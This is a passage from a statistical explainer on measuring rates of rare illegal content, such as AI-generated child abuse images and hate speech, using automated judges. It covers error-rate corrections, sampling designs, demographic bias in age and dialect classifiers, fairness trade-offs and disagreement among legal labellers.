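Dorner and colleagues also prove that the factor can't exceed two when the judge agrees with the reference labels no more often than the tested model gives a good answer. They were considering new models more capable than the judge, but the result also matters for rare harms. In the running example, 99% of the images are lawful, so a judge that never flagged anything would be right about 99% of them. Any judge less accurate than that, including the one in the example at 97.9%, can at most halve the number of labels needed.

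Their experiments tested knowledge questions and chatbot answers rather than harm. The possible saving stayed below a factor of two, except in a few cases where strong judges assessed a much weaker model.

For a rare harm, the best way to raise the limit is to reduce false flags. In the running example, increasing the judge's specificity from 98% to 99.9% while keeping its sensitivity at 90% would raise the limit from 1.38 to 5.2. Increasing the sensitivity to 100% while keeping the specificity at 98% would raise it only to about 1.5.

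Rogan–Gladen needs an even more accurate judge before it saves labels. A condition in Lee and colleagues' paper implies that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity can't beat the labels alone if both are below 85.4%, whatever the true rate. At a true rate of 1%, both need to be about 99%. On Chatbot Arena, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough at any true rate, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier set of comparisons.

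### When a correction breaks down

#### Estimates below zero

The Rogan–Gladen estimate is negative whenever the reported rate is lower than the estimated false positive rate. In the running example, about 8% of validation sets with 500 lawful images would produce a negative estimate by chance. When the estimate is negative, the evaluator should report zero along with the upper end of the interval, since a corrected rate of zero doesn't mean there is no illegal material. Rounding negative estimates up to zero makes an average over many days or models too high, so it is better to average before rounding.

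A strongly negative estimate suggests that the error rates don't apply to the material. On the MLCommons benchmark, for example, the correction would put the true rate for plain requests about violent crime at about −80%, which is too far below zero to be due to chance.

#### A judge no better than chance

If a judge flags illegal and lawful images equally often, sensitivity plus specificity equals 1, and the Rogan–Gladen correction divides by zero. Judges only slightly better than chance give very wide intervals. In several of Chen and colleagues' comparisons, the sum was 1.14, so the correction multiplied the uncertainty from other sources by about seven. If the sum is below 1, the judge flags lawful images more often than illegal ones. Prediction-powered inference still works in these cases, because the weight it gives a useless judge goes towards zero and the estimate approaches the one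 from the labels alone.

#### A judge that flags nothing

In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. An automated check flagged none of 100 test conversations, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the language model behind the check wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125. These notes had no effect on the result because the check failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule.

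If the reported rate is zero, the Rogan–Gladen estimate can't be above zero, whatever the sensitivity. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such a result can't limit the true rate without human data. An evaluator who knows the sensitivity can still calculate an upper limit. By the *rule of three*, no flags in 100 conversations means that the underlying share of flags is probably below 3%. The true rate is then below about 3.3% if the sensitivity is 90%, or 15% if it is 20%. In this case the check had caught none of the 23 defects, so there was no useful limit. Human labels on a random sample would still have given an estimate, because prediction-powered inference relies on the labels alone when the judge flags nothing.

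#### Repeated outputs from one prompt

The formulas assume that the images are independent, but an evaluator may generate many images from each prompt. Suppose the 10,000 images come from 100 prompts with 100 images each, and verdicts on images from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.1. A standard formula from survey sampling divides the sample size by 1 + 99 × 0.1, so the 10,000 images give only as much information as about 917 independent ones. The margin around the reported rate grows from ±0.33 to about ±1.1 points. The same applies to validation images that come from a few prompts.

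The solution with the bootstrap is to redraw whole prompts instead of single images. Einwiller and colleagues did this for realistic writing tasks, which were a sample of what users might ask. They kept the questionnaire statements fixed and redrew only the repeated runs, because they considered the list of statements complete. An evaluator who keeps a set of harmful requests fixed in this way gets an interval that applies only to those requests, not to everything users might type.

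Having the judge assess each image several times doesn't make up for a lack of images or labels. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* took repeated votes from the Qwen3 models on one dataset and found that the errors in those votes had a correlation of at least 0.94. For the smallest model, a majority of five votes was right 48.2% of the time, compared with 46.3% for a single vote.

#### A judge updated after validation

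The judge's error rates apply only to the model version and prompt for which they were measured. Suppose the provider updates the judge in the running example, and its specificity rises from 98% to 98.5%. The reported rate falls to 2.39%, and correcting it with the old error rates gives 0.44%. The rate of harm appears to have fallen by more than half, although only the judge has changed.

Equally accurate judges can report different harm rates, so checking that a new judge is as accurate as the old one doesn't rule out a change in the reported rate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found no reliable change in accuracy between successive releases of MiniMax's models on three datasets, but those releases could still report different harm rates.

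After an update, the evaluator can run the new judge on the old validation items and recalculate its error rates without collecting new reference labels, as long as those items still resemble the current material. When a rate changes suddenly, Pinterest also has the judge label the same sample again, and experts check the flagged items that affect the estimate most. If the judge caused the change, the company corrects the figures for the affected days.

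Evaluators should also record how the software counts answers it can't read. In one experiment in the same paper, the software counted an unreadable first answer as a vote for option A. In a harm evaluation, counting unreadable answers as "safe" would lower the reported rate even if the judge and the images stayed the same.

### Sampling for a rare harm

With a harm rate of 1%, a random sample of 1,000 images contains about 990 lawful ones, most of which the judge classifies easily. The evaluator can make better use of human labels by dividing the images into groups, or *strata*, according to the judge's verdict or score. People then label a random sample from each stratum, and the evaluator weights each stratum's result by its share of all images. The judge's output affects only how images are grouped and sampled, so its errors don't bias the estimate.

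In the running example, the judge flagged 288 images and left 9,712 unflagged. The table compares three ways to allocate 1,000 labels among these images.

| Which images get labels | Margin of error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 1,000 at random | ±0.62 |
| 29 flagged and 971 unflagged, in proportion to the strata | ±0.54 |
| All 288 flagged and 712 unflagged | ±0.29 |

Labelling every flagged image is worth about as much as labelling 4,400 randomly chosen images. The limit of 1.38 that follows from Dorner and colleagues' formula doesn't apply here, because it assumes the evaluator chooses which images to label without looking at the verdicts.

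The margin of ±0.29 points is only a guide, since the 712 unflagged images will contain less than one illegal image on average. If the labellers find none, which will happen nearly half the time, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.42% for the unflagged images. With the 90 illegal images found among the flagged ones, that puts the overall rate between 0.9% and about 1.3% of the 10,000 images. Each illegal image found among the 712 represents almost 14 images and raises the estimate by 0.14 points.

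Strata can also group items with similar judge scores. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, recommend starting with proportional sampling from such strata. When each natural group of items, such as a type of task, was divided into ten strata, the best simple correction based on the scores reduced the average squared error by only another 1% to 5%. Likewise, in the table, proportional sampling by verdict achieves almost the same margin as weighted prediction-powered inference. Fisch and Maynez (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, combine stratification with prediction-powered inference and expect the greatest benefit where the judge's accuracy differs between strata.

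Labeling some strata more heavily than others can help more but is riskier. Liu and colleagues found that it sometimes increased the error, because too few labels went to items on which the judge was confident but people's answers varied. Their data covered preferences between answers and whether sources supported an answer, not rare harms. For illegal images, the equivalent mistake would be to label only high-scoring images and miss a kind of illegal image that the judge always scores low.

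Pinterest guards against this by giving every item some chance of selection, however low its risk score. Dobi and colleagues advise against making the sampling too uneven, because a few heavily weighted items could then dominate the estimate. They track both the number of violations found and the *effective sample size*, which falls as the weights become more uneven.

### How many labels to buy

For a rare harm, the precision of the estimated rate depends mainly on how many illegal items the labellers find. They need to find about 15 to estimate the rate to within 50% of its value, and almost 100 to estimate it to within 20%. The table shows how many randomly sampled items they would have to label to find that many without using an automated judge.

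| True rate | Labels for ±50% of the rate | Labels for ±20% of the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 140 | 860 |
| 1% | 1,500 | 9,500 |
| 0.1% | 15,000 | 96,000 |

For a single measurement, Rogan–Gladen needs a large validation set to reach the same precision. At a true rate of 1%, the judge in the running example would need about 3,800 lawful images in its validation set to achieve ±50%, even with unlimited verdicts. With verdicts on only 10,000 images, it would need about 8,700 lawful images in that set.

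The advantage of Rogan–Gladen is that an evaluator can reuse the validation set. Labelling a new random sample every month for a year would take about 18,000 labels, while the validation set needs 8,700 lawful images and a few hundred illegal ones. This saving requires the judge, the prompt and the kinds of images to stay the same all year. Any error in the estimated specificity would shift all twelve monthly figures in the same direction, so it would largely cancel in comparisons between months, but averaging the months would not remove it.

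An evaluator who doesn't know roughly how common the harm is can label a small pilot sample first and use it to decide how to allocate the remaining labels. Counting the pilot labels towards the final estimate as well can make the confidence interval unreliable. When Liu and colleagues did this, their nominal 95% intervals contained the correct value only 88% to 94% of the time on one dataset. Leaving the pilot out of the final estimate avoids this problem but wastes those labels, so with a small budget it may be better to fix the allocation in advance.

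## What happens when errors fall more on some groups than on others?

The corrections described so far treat a judge's sensitivity and specificity as single numbers, but each is an average over many kinds of people. A judge may make more mistakes about some people shown in images or described in posts than about others. It may also misread some authors, for example because they write in a dialect or language that was rare in its training data. The people who label the reference data may also be biased, and checking the judge against their labels can't reveal that bias.

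### A gap that doesn't exist

Suppose a platform gets equal numbers of posts from two groups of authors, A and B. In both groups, 1% of posts are illegal, and the judge catches 90% of them. Its specificity is 99% for group A but only 95% for group B. The table shows the judge's raw results and the results after each of three versions of the Rogan–Gladen correction.

| | Group A | Group B | All posts |
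|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Reported rate | 1.89% | 5.85% | 3.87% |
| Corrected with each group's own error rates | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Corrected with pooled error rates, half the validation set from each group | −1.3% | 3.3% | 1% |
| Corrected with pooled error rates, 90% of the validation set from group A | 0.6% | 5.0% | 2.8% |

The judge flags group B's lawful posts five times as often as group A's, which makes group B appear to post illegal material three times as often.

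If 90% of the validation set comes from group A, the pooled specificity is 98.6%, while the average specificity across the platform's posts is 97%. The correction then removes too few false flags, so the estimated overall rate is 2.8% instead of 1%. It also makes the comparison between groups worse, because group B now appears to have nine times group A's rate. A validation set with the same mix of groups as the platform corrects the overall rate but not the rate for each group.

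A change in who uses the platform can also look like a change in harm. If group B's share of posts grows from 50% to 70%, the reported rate rises from 3.87% to 4.66%, even though authors in both groups behave as before.

### Age estimates by sex, age and region of birth

The most detailed evidence on age comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests age-estimation software on millions of official photographs. The August 2025 update of *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) covers 33 algorithms. One of its main measures is how often software estimates that someone under 18 is 25 or older. NIST calls this a false positive because a shop would wrongly accept the customer. The same error would make an evaluator counting images of minors miss one, even if the evaluator cautiously counted everyone estimated to be under 25.

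On photographs taken in immigration offices, 30 of the 33 algorithms missed girls aged 14 to 17 more often than boys. The newest version from the company Yoti missed 5.6% of girls and 0.8% of boys. Its average error was 3.1 years for girls and 1.6 years for boys.

The results also vary by region of birth. The next table shows the share of 17-year-olds whom five algorithms judged to be 25 or older, with margins of error of up to about 5 percentage points.

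| Algorithm | Girls, West Africa | Girls, East Europe | Boys, West Africa | Boys, East Europe | Boys, East Asia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regula 000 | 9% | 2% | 3% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Innovatrics 001 | 22% | 2% | 6% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Dermalog 001 | 7% | 31% | 9% | 4% | 7% |
| Neurotechnology 000 | 64% | 12% | 84% | 6% | 36% |
| Neurotechnology 001 | 9% | 14% | 10% | 6% | 37% |

Girls born in West Africa had the highest miss rate with 25 of the 33 algorithms, but Dermalog's algorithm missed girls from East Europe most often. The second version of Neurotechnology's algorithm cut the miss rate for West African boys from 84% to 10% but left the rate for East Asian boys almost unchanged. So an evaluator can't assume that a judge has the usual pattern of errors, or that its pattern will stay the same after an update.

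Comparisons between groups also have to hold age constant. Regula's miss rate, averaged over both sexes and six regions, was 0.1% at age 14 and 2.4% at 17. If the girls in a set of images are mostly 17 and the boys mostly 14, the software will miss a larger share of the girls even if its miss rate at each age is the same for both sexes. Hanaoka and colleagues warn that a test set with an unrepresentative mix of ages and sexes gives unrepresentative results.

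Image quality can change which group has the higher error rate. Youverse's software missed 5.1% of girls and 2.6% of boys in the office photographs. In webcam photographs taken at the border, it missed 14.3% of girls and 24.8% of boys. So error rates from clean portraits may not apply to images that chatbot users upload or generate.

NIST (2026) summarises the differences between regions with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality. Differences can be harmful even when the Gini is low. Among 17-year-old boys, one Idemia algorithm had a high Gini of 0.75, but its miss rates ranged only from 0% to 3%. The Hangzhuo AIlu algorithm had a low Gini of 0.15, but its miss rates ranged from 34% to 68%. Differences in percentage points matter more for a count, and the range was 34 points for the second algorithm, compared with 3 for the first.

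Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that average errors and demographic gaps fell among the newest algorithms, submitted by May 2026. Dermalog's latest version had the lowest false positive rate, 1.7%, with a cut-off of 25. But no algorithm is best for every purpose. Singal (2026), in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case*, reports that the rankings change with demographics, image resolution, the cut-off and the weight given to each age.

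When minors are rare, misses affect the overall rate much less than false flags do. If 1% of the people shown are minors, missing 22% of them instead of 2% lowers the reported rate by only 0.2 percentage points. Differences in false flags can change the reported rate by much more. According to Biometric Update, a new algorithm from Entrust had a false negative rate of 6.0% for females and 12.8% for males. NIST uses "false negative" to mean that the software judges someone too young who is in fact old enough. If those rates applied to a set of images showing only adults, the software would wrongly flag 6.0% of the images of women and 12.8% of the images of men as showing minors.

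Software that overestimates female ages would produce both patterns, more missed girls and fewer false flags on women. Even a small bias matters. Suppose the age estimator from the earlier example, whose errors have a standard deviation of 4 years, overestimates female ages by one year on average. The measured rate would be 4.8% in a set of 9,900 men aged 25 and 100 boys aged 14, but 3.0% in the equivalent set of women and girls.

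Errors can also be consistent across images of the same person. Hanaoka and colleagues ran age estimators on 1,991 self-portraits by the artist Noah Kalina, who has photographed himself almost daily since 2000. The estimates were almost always too high, typically by around five years. If users make thousands of images of one young-looking celebrity, the errors won't average out.

### General vision models and generated faces

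There is less evidence on general-purpose models. *VLAgeBench* (2026), a benchmark of age estimation by models that read both images and text, cites work in which GPT-4o could estimate ages without special training but had some difficulty with extreme age groups. It also cites large accuracy gaps by gender and ethnicity in two older models, CLIP and BLIP. An evaluator who uses a current model as a judge would have to measure that model's own gaps.

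Researchers disagree about how well software estimates children's ages. *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* (2026) warns that models trained mostly on adults do this poorly, and that accuracy falls sharply in adolescence, which includes the legal working ages. In NIST tests on visa photographs from Mexico, however, the best algorithm had an average error of 0.34 years for babies under one, compared with 3.5 years for 30-year-olds. The warning is based on public benchmarks, while the NIST result comes from commercial software, which may explain some of the difference. Neither finding gives the error rate at a particular legal threshold, so the child labour paper recommends measuring how often software mistakes a 15- or 17-year-old for someone over the limit, instead of relying on the average error.

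Human labellers aren't necessarily a better standard. *Can Text-to-Image Generative Models Accurately Depict Age* (2025) cites a comparison in which Amazon's Rekognition software estimated age more accurately than people did in 9 of 12 demographic categories.

AI-generated faces present a different problem, because the person shown has no real age, sex or birthplace to check against. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men* (2026) tested a classifier called FairFace on portraits from eight image generators. The researchers asked each generator for 100 images of every combination of gender, race and age group, then compared FairFace's answers with the prompts. This shows whether the classifier agrees with the prompt, but a generator asked for a young woman may draw someone who looks 15. Under the English law on pseudo-photographs, the test is the impression the image conveys.

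### Dialect and identity terms

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review, describes two influential 2019 studies of unequal errors in judging speech. One found that features of African American English were correlated with toxicity labels in widely used datasets, and that models trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in the dialect as offensive. In the other, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five datasets and found the same kind of bias in all five.

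When a harm is rare, a twofold difference in false positive rates has a large effect on reported rates. If the false positive rate in the running example doubled from 2% to 4% for one group, that group's reported rate would rise from 2.88% to 4.86%, even though its true rate stayed at 1%.

Words that name a group can also mislead a judge. Research from 2018 found that a classifier may treat identity terms as signs of toxicity if they appear too often in its abusive training examples. In 2021, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes ran a popular toxicity scorer on tweets by prominent US drag queens. A significant number of the drag queens' accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

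A common test for this kind of bias swaps the identity terms in a sentence and checks whether the verdict changes, but it can miss bias against a dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes an earlier study in which language models expressed fairly positive stereotypes about African Americans when the text mentioned race, but negative judgments when only the dialect implied it. It also cites evidence that harmful-content detectors disproportionately flag text resembling African American English, even when it doesn't mention race. An evaluator therefore needs test posts in the dialect that match standard English posts in meaning.

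*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) used such pairs of texts to test reward models, which act as judges by scoring a language model's answers during training. On average, the scores matched human preferences 4% less accurately for African American English than for what the researchers call White Mainstream English. The reward models also often gave the mainstream version of a text the higher score. The accuracy gap can't be used to correct a harm rate, because these models judge the quality of answers rather than their harm. To make that correction, an evaluator would need to know how much of the gap comes from false flags and how much from misses.

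*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports more bias when a model compares two texts directly, so results from paired texts may overstate the bias of a judge that sees one post at a time.

The same arithmetic applies to languages. A judge with 99% specificity in English and 95% in another language would produce the same false gap as the one between groups A and B. An average accuracy across all languages would hide the difference in specificity, which is one reason EU law requires the largest platforms to report the accuracy of their automated moderation by language.

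### When the reference labels are biased

Labels depend on who provides them. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* describes a 2022 study in which annotators with stronger racist beliefs labelled anti-Black language toxic less often and African American English toxic more often.

Even personality may affect whether people call a post hate speech. In *Hateful Person or Hateful Model*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) asked 293 people at a university whether each of 20 posts was hate speech, and for their type under Myers–Briggs, a popular way of sorting people into 16 personalities. The share of posts that people called hate speech ranged from under 50% for three types to 67.5% for another. Some of this spread is probably due to chance, since there were only 18 people per type on average.

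The same researchers then told small language models to answer as each of the 16 personalities. In one dataset, Qwen2.5-7B gave different verdicts on 63% of the posts when answering as two personalities that differ in only one of four traits. Giving a judge a persona, perhaps to imitate a typical member of the public, may therefore change the reported rate considerably.

Biased labels do more damage than a biased judge, because every correction for the judge's errors relies on the labels. Suppose that 1% of group B's posts are illegal, and the labellers recognise all of these but also mark 3% of the group's lawful posts as illegal. The rate calculated from the labels is then 3.97%. A judge that always agreed with the labellers would appear to make no errors, so its rate of 3.97% would not be corrected.

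A judge that was right about every post would do worse in this check. It would flag the 1% of posts that are truly illegal, but its sensitivity would appear to be 25%, because it would flag about a quarter of the posts that the labellers marked as illegal. The Rogan–Gladen correction would then raise the estimate from 1% to 3.97%. Prediction-powered inference would introduce the same error.

### Correcting each group separately

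If the reference labels are sound, an evaluator can estimate the judge's error rates for each group, correct each group's reported rate, and average the results, weighted by each group's share of the material. This gives the right answer for groups A and B, but it requires many labels, especially for the group on which the judge does worst. To get each group's margin of error down to ±0.5 percentage points, the evaluator would need about 1,900 labeled lawful posts from group A and about 9,900 from group B, even if specificity were the only source of uncertainty.

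Dividing people into more detailed groups multiplies the amount of data needed. NIST divides people by sex and six regions of birth, which makes 12 groups at every age. Even its huge collection of photographs included only 316 office photographs of 17-year-old boys from West Africa.

Reweighting takes less work if the evaluator already has a validation set with the wrong mix. In the set with 90% of its posts from group A, posts from group A would get a weight of 0.56 and posts from group B a weight of 5. The weighted specificity would then be 97%, and the corrected overall rate would be 1%. The estimate would be less precise, because half of the result would depend on a tenth of the labels. With 1,000 lawful posts in this set, the specificity would be about as uncertain as with 240 posts split evenly between the groups.

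Weights can correct only for characteristics that the evaluator has recorded. If the judge also does badly on posts by teenagers, balancing the dialects won't fix that problem. The weights must also match the material being measured, so they need updating when the platform's users change.

An evaluator who needs only the overall rate can avoid these problems by labelling a random sample of the material being measured. Prediction-powered inference then measures the judge's errors on the actual mix of people, so the evaluator doesn't have to define the groups. Comparing groups still requires enough labels in each. If group B wrote only 10% of the posts and 1% of its posts were illegal, a random sample of 1,000 posts would contain about 100 from group B, of which about one would be illegal.

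### When group membership is a guess

Platforms often don't know an author's dialect or the ethnicity of someone in a photograph. NIST has official records of sex and country of birth, and uses region of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity. It excludes countries such as the United Kingdom and the United States, where large-scale immigration makes birthplace a poor guide to ethnicity. Most evaluators have no such records and would have to guess the group with another classifier.

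That classifier makes mistakes too. According to *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men*, FairFace is right about gender 97% of the time, race 90% and age group 73%. Suppose a classifier identifies group A and group B correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to the judge's. Then 10% of the posts it assigns to each group come from the other group. The reported rates become 2.29% and 5.45%, so the gap looks smaller than the one between the real groups.

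Correcting these rates with error rates from the real groups gives 1.4% for group A and 0.5% for group B. The true rates are equal, but group A now appears almost three times as bad as group B, whereas group B appeared worse before the correction.

The solution is to run the group classifier on the validation set too and measure the judge's error rates within each guessed group. In this example, the judge's specificity is 98.6% for posts assigned to group A and 95.4% for those assigned to group B, and both corrected rates are 1%. This works only if the validation set has the same mix of groups as the platform. If 90% of the validation posts come from group A, half of those assigned to group B will actually belong to group A, and the corrected rate for group B will be 2.8%.

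Small groups are especially hard to study this way. If group B wrote only 5% of the posts, the same classifier would assign 14% of all posts to group B, and about two-thirds of those would be from group A. The same effect makes most flags false when a harm is rare.

The errors of the classifier that assigns people to groups may also be related to the judge's errors. For example, a classifier that guesses the age group of the person shown is likely to fail on the same faces as a judge that estimates age. Error rates by guessed age group could then be misleading even with a perfectly matched validation set.

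### Why fairness criteria conflict

People who call a judge fair may mean different things. They may mean that it has the same sensitivity and specificity for every group, so that people who write lawful posts face the same risk of a false flag. They may mean that it has equal precision, so that a flag is equally likely to be right whoever wrote the post. Or they may mean that its scores are calibrated within each group, so that a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance that the post is unlawful in every group.

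When the groups have different true rates, an imperfect judge generally can't meet all of these conditions. Suppose that a judge has 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity for two groups, with true rates of 1% and 10%. Its precision is 31% for the first group and 83% for the second. The reason is a relation that the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published in 2017, in a study of scores that predict reoffending:

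false positive rate = sensitivity × [(1 − precision) / precision] × [true rate / (1 − true rate)]

If a judge has the same sensitivity and the same precision for two groups, its false positive rate in each group must be proportional to the odds that a post in that group is unlawful (the unlawful share divided by the lawful share). If 1% of posts are unlawful in the first group and 10% in the second, a lawful post must be 11 times as likely to be flagged in the second group, unless the judge never flags lawful posts.

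Calibration leads to a similar conflict. Let *a* be the average score of illegal posts and *b* the average score of lawful ones. In a group with calibrated scores, the average score equals the true rate, which means that

true rate × (1 − *a*) = (1 − true rate) × *b*

Unless the judge is perfect, with *a* equal to 1 and *b* equal to 0, only one true rate satisfies this equation for given values of *a* and *b*. So if an imperfect judge's scores are calibrated in two groups with different true rates, the average scores of illegal posts, lawful posts or both must differ between the groups. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved this in 2016.

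For counting, calibration within groups is the most useful of these properties, because the average score then gives the right rate for each group and for all posts together. Equal error rates keep the groups in the right order if the judge does better than chance, but the measured rates can still be far too high. Equal precision doesn't guarantee even the right order. If two groups have a true rate of 1% and the judge has 50% precision on both, but its sensitivity is 90% for one and 45% for the other, the measured rates will be 1.8% and 0.9%.

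For a count, the judge's error rates don't have to be equal across groups as long as the evaluator knows them. The judge has unequal specificity and unequal precision for groups A and B, yet correcting each group separately gives exactly 1% for both. Unequal error rates matter more when a platform uses the judge to remove posts. Group B's authors would lose five times as many lawful posts as group A's, and correcting the statistics afterwards wouldn't bring the posts back.

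## Whose answer counts as correct when a judge is checked?

Biased labels distort every correction that relies on them, so an evaluator needs to know whose labels to trust. Only a court can decide with authority whether something falls into a legal category, but courts rule on a tiny share of what people post or generate. So evaluators have to get most of their labels from people who predict how a court would rule.

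### Who can supply the labels

Court rulings make poor validation data even when an evaluator can find enough of them. A post usually reaches court only after someone has complained, the police have identified a suspect and a prosecutor has judged the case strong. Zufall and colleagues searched Twitter, news sites, law forums and court databases for hateful posts that had featured in court decisions, and found 80. Their annotators judged only 6.2% of these posts punishable under the EU's rule on incitement. The people who wrote the rest may have been acquitted or convicted of other offences, such as insult.

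An acquittal doesn't show that a post was lawful either, because the prosecution may have failed to prove who wrote it. Posts that lead to acquittals are also likely to be harder to judge than ordinary lawful posts. Suppose an automated judge flags 30% of them but only 2% of lawful posts in general. An evaluator who used 30% as the false positive rate would get a negative corrected rate of unlawful posts for any platform where the judge flagged fewer than 30% of posts.

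Prosecutors can label posts that never went to court, but in Germany they would have to investigate each punishable one. Zufall and colleagues therefore gave prosecutors from a cybercrime centre 156 invented posts. Volunteers wrote such posts after seeing real examples, and the posts were nearly indistinguishable in form from real hate speech, though their topics may have been skewed. Even excellent labels on invented posts can be a poor guide to how a judge performs on an ordinary day's posts.

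Lawyers outside the prosecution service don't have this problem, but their time is expensive. The three experts in the study by Korre and colleagues each spent about three hours reading the laws of Greece, Italy and the UK, and about seven hours applying them to 100 tweets, or about 1.4 minutes per tweet for each country. At this pace, labelling the 1,500 random posts needed to measure a 1% rate to within half its value would take each expert about 35 hours per country, or about 105 hours in total for three experts.

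| Source of labels | What the label measures | Cost | How it errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | Guilt under one law, on the evidence heard | Rulings are scarce and slow to collect | Unusual cases, acquittals for lack of proof |
| Prosecutors and specialist lawyers | The likely legal outcome | High | Missing context, differing readings of the law |
| Hotline analysts | Whether an image meets a statute, as the hotline reads it | High, and the hotline needs legal permission | Uncertain ages, material that is not a random sample |
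| Trained moderators | Whether an item breaks a platform's policy | Moderate | The policy is broader or narrower than the law |
| Crowd workers | What ordinary people find hateful or indecent | Low | They don't know the legal test |

Crowd workers had labelled all 100 tweets as hateful, including many that no expert considered prosecutable. But for some legal elements, ordinary people's judgments may match the legal test better than lawyers' do. English juries decide whether an image is indecent, so a panel of lay people would be a natural source of labels if an evaluator could lawfully show them the images.

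### Analysts who apply a statute

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse images from the internet, has legal permission to view, assess and keep them. IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that in 2025 its analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as showing realistic child sexual abuse. They placed 65% of the 3,443 videos in their most severe category.

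These labels are much closer to the legal category than a nudity detector's output, but analysts also lack some of the information they need. AI images are now so realistic that analysts can often recognise one as synthetic only because they know the victim and that the event never happened. They may therefore mistake some AI images of unknown or invented children for photographs. UK law prohibits both, so these errors would lower the count of AI images without changing the count of illegal images.

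The 8,029 is also a count, not a rate, because nobody knows how many AI images are online. IWF found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. That probably reflects a real increase, but the figure also depends on how many reports come in and where the analysts search. An evaluator could use the analysts' labels to check how many illegal images a judge catches, but would need other material to measure how often it flags lawful ones.

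### How much do legal experts agree?

If two lawyers label the same posts, the share on which they agree can look impressive just because most posts are obviously lawful. Suppose each lawyer marks 10 of 100 posts as illegal, and 5 of these are the same posts. They agree on 90 posts, the 5 that both mark and the 85 that neither does. But if each had picked 10 posts at random, they would still have agreed on 82 on average. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

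kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The lawyers agreed on 90% of posts, and chance agreement was 82%, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If each lawyer had marked 50 posts and they had still agreed on 90, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.80. A low kappa for a rare category is therefore not directly comparable with a high one for a common category.

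The table shows kappa for pairs of labellers in two studies of hate speech law.

| Labellers | Protected group targeted | Hatred or violence incited | Whole offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zufall and colleagues: two lay annotators | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Zufall and colleagues: a lawyer with each lay annotator | 0.52 and 0.70 | 0.69 and 0.52 | 0.43 and 0.37 |
| Korre and colleagues: three experts, Greek law | – | – | 0.12 to 0.25 |
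| Korre and colleagues: three experts, Italian law | – | – | 0.31 to 0.59 |
| Korre and colleagues: three experts, UK law | – | – | 0.30 to 0.61 |

These figures are low for labels meant to be the standard. If the two lay annotators each marked 40 of the 1,000 German posts as punishable, a kappa of 0.33 would mean they had only about 14 of those posts in common. Zufall and colleagues conclude that people agree on the facts of a post but disagree on how to interpret them. Inciting hatred was the hardest element, and one lay annotator agreed with the lawyer on it no more than chance would predict. But that result is uncertain, because the lawyer labelled only 101 posts and few posts in the dataset incite hatred.

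The German prosecutors did much better, with high agreement on the invented posts. The experts in the other study were less specialised: a doctoral candidate in criminal law, a master's student in criminology and someone with a master's degree in European law. The low figures may therefore partly reflect inexperience with these offences.

Disagreement between labellers makes a judge look worse than it is. If a judge exactly copied one of the two lawyers in the example, and the evaluator checked it against the other's labels, its measured sensitivity would be 50%. The evaluator might then spend months trying to improve a judge that already performs as well as a lawyer.

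High agreement doesn't show that labels are valid. Two analysts with the same training might both take a 19-year-old for 16. Prosecutors in one office may share a reading of the law that a higher court would reject. Annotators who follow a manual that leaves out the public-peace element in German law could reach a kappa of 1 and still label many lawful posts as illegal. Kappa measures only how much labellers agree, so an evaluator also needs someone to compare the instructions with the statute and check some labels against decided cases.

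### When competent lawyers differ

Some disagreements are slips, such as overlooking a word, that labellers would correct on a second look, but others remain however carefully people work. One of the tweets that divided the experts read "Deport them all! #BuildThatWall". Two experts didn't think it necessarily showed a racial motive. The third considered the political climate at the time and the reference to the wall on the US–Mexico border, and judged the tweet prosecutable. Korre and colleagues don't regard either view as wrong, and point out that the instructions should have settled whether labellers may use such background knowledge.

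Clearer instructions would resolve that part of the disagreement, but not whether the tweet, read in context, incites hatred. A court would have to decide that, and two courts might decide differently. This is *indeterminacy*, meaning that more than one answer is defensible. Adding labellers reduces the effect of slips, which tend to average out, but for an indeterminate item it only gives a better estimate of how opinion is divided.

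The evaluator must then choose a rule for turning divided opinions into one label, and this choice can matter more than the judge's errors. The next table shows the share of the 100 tweets that would count as prosecutable under each of three possible rules.

| Law | All three experts agree | At least two agree | At least one says so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greek | 4% | 20% | 52% |
| Italian | 9% | 25% | 42% |
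| UK | 8% | 19% | 41% |

Under Greek law, the "true rate" is 4% or 52%, depending on the rule for deciding which tweets count as illegal. All 100 tweets came from a set labelled as hateful, so the spread would be narrower for ordinary posts, most of which no lawyer would consider illegal. But a rate calculated from a majority vote doesn't show this spread, and neither does the confidence interval around that rate.

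Criminal law's presumption of innocence applies mainly to doubts about facts, such as who wrote a post. When the doubt is about what a statute means, the court has to decide, so the presumption doesn't make every divided case lawful.

### Forcing a single answer can select the wrong judge

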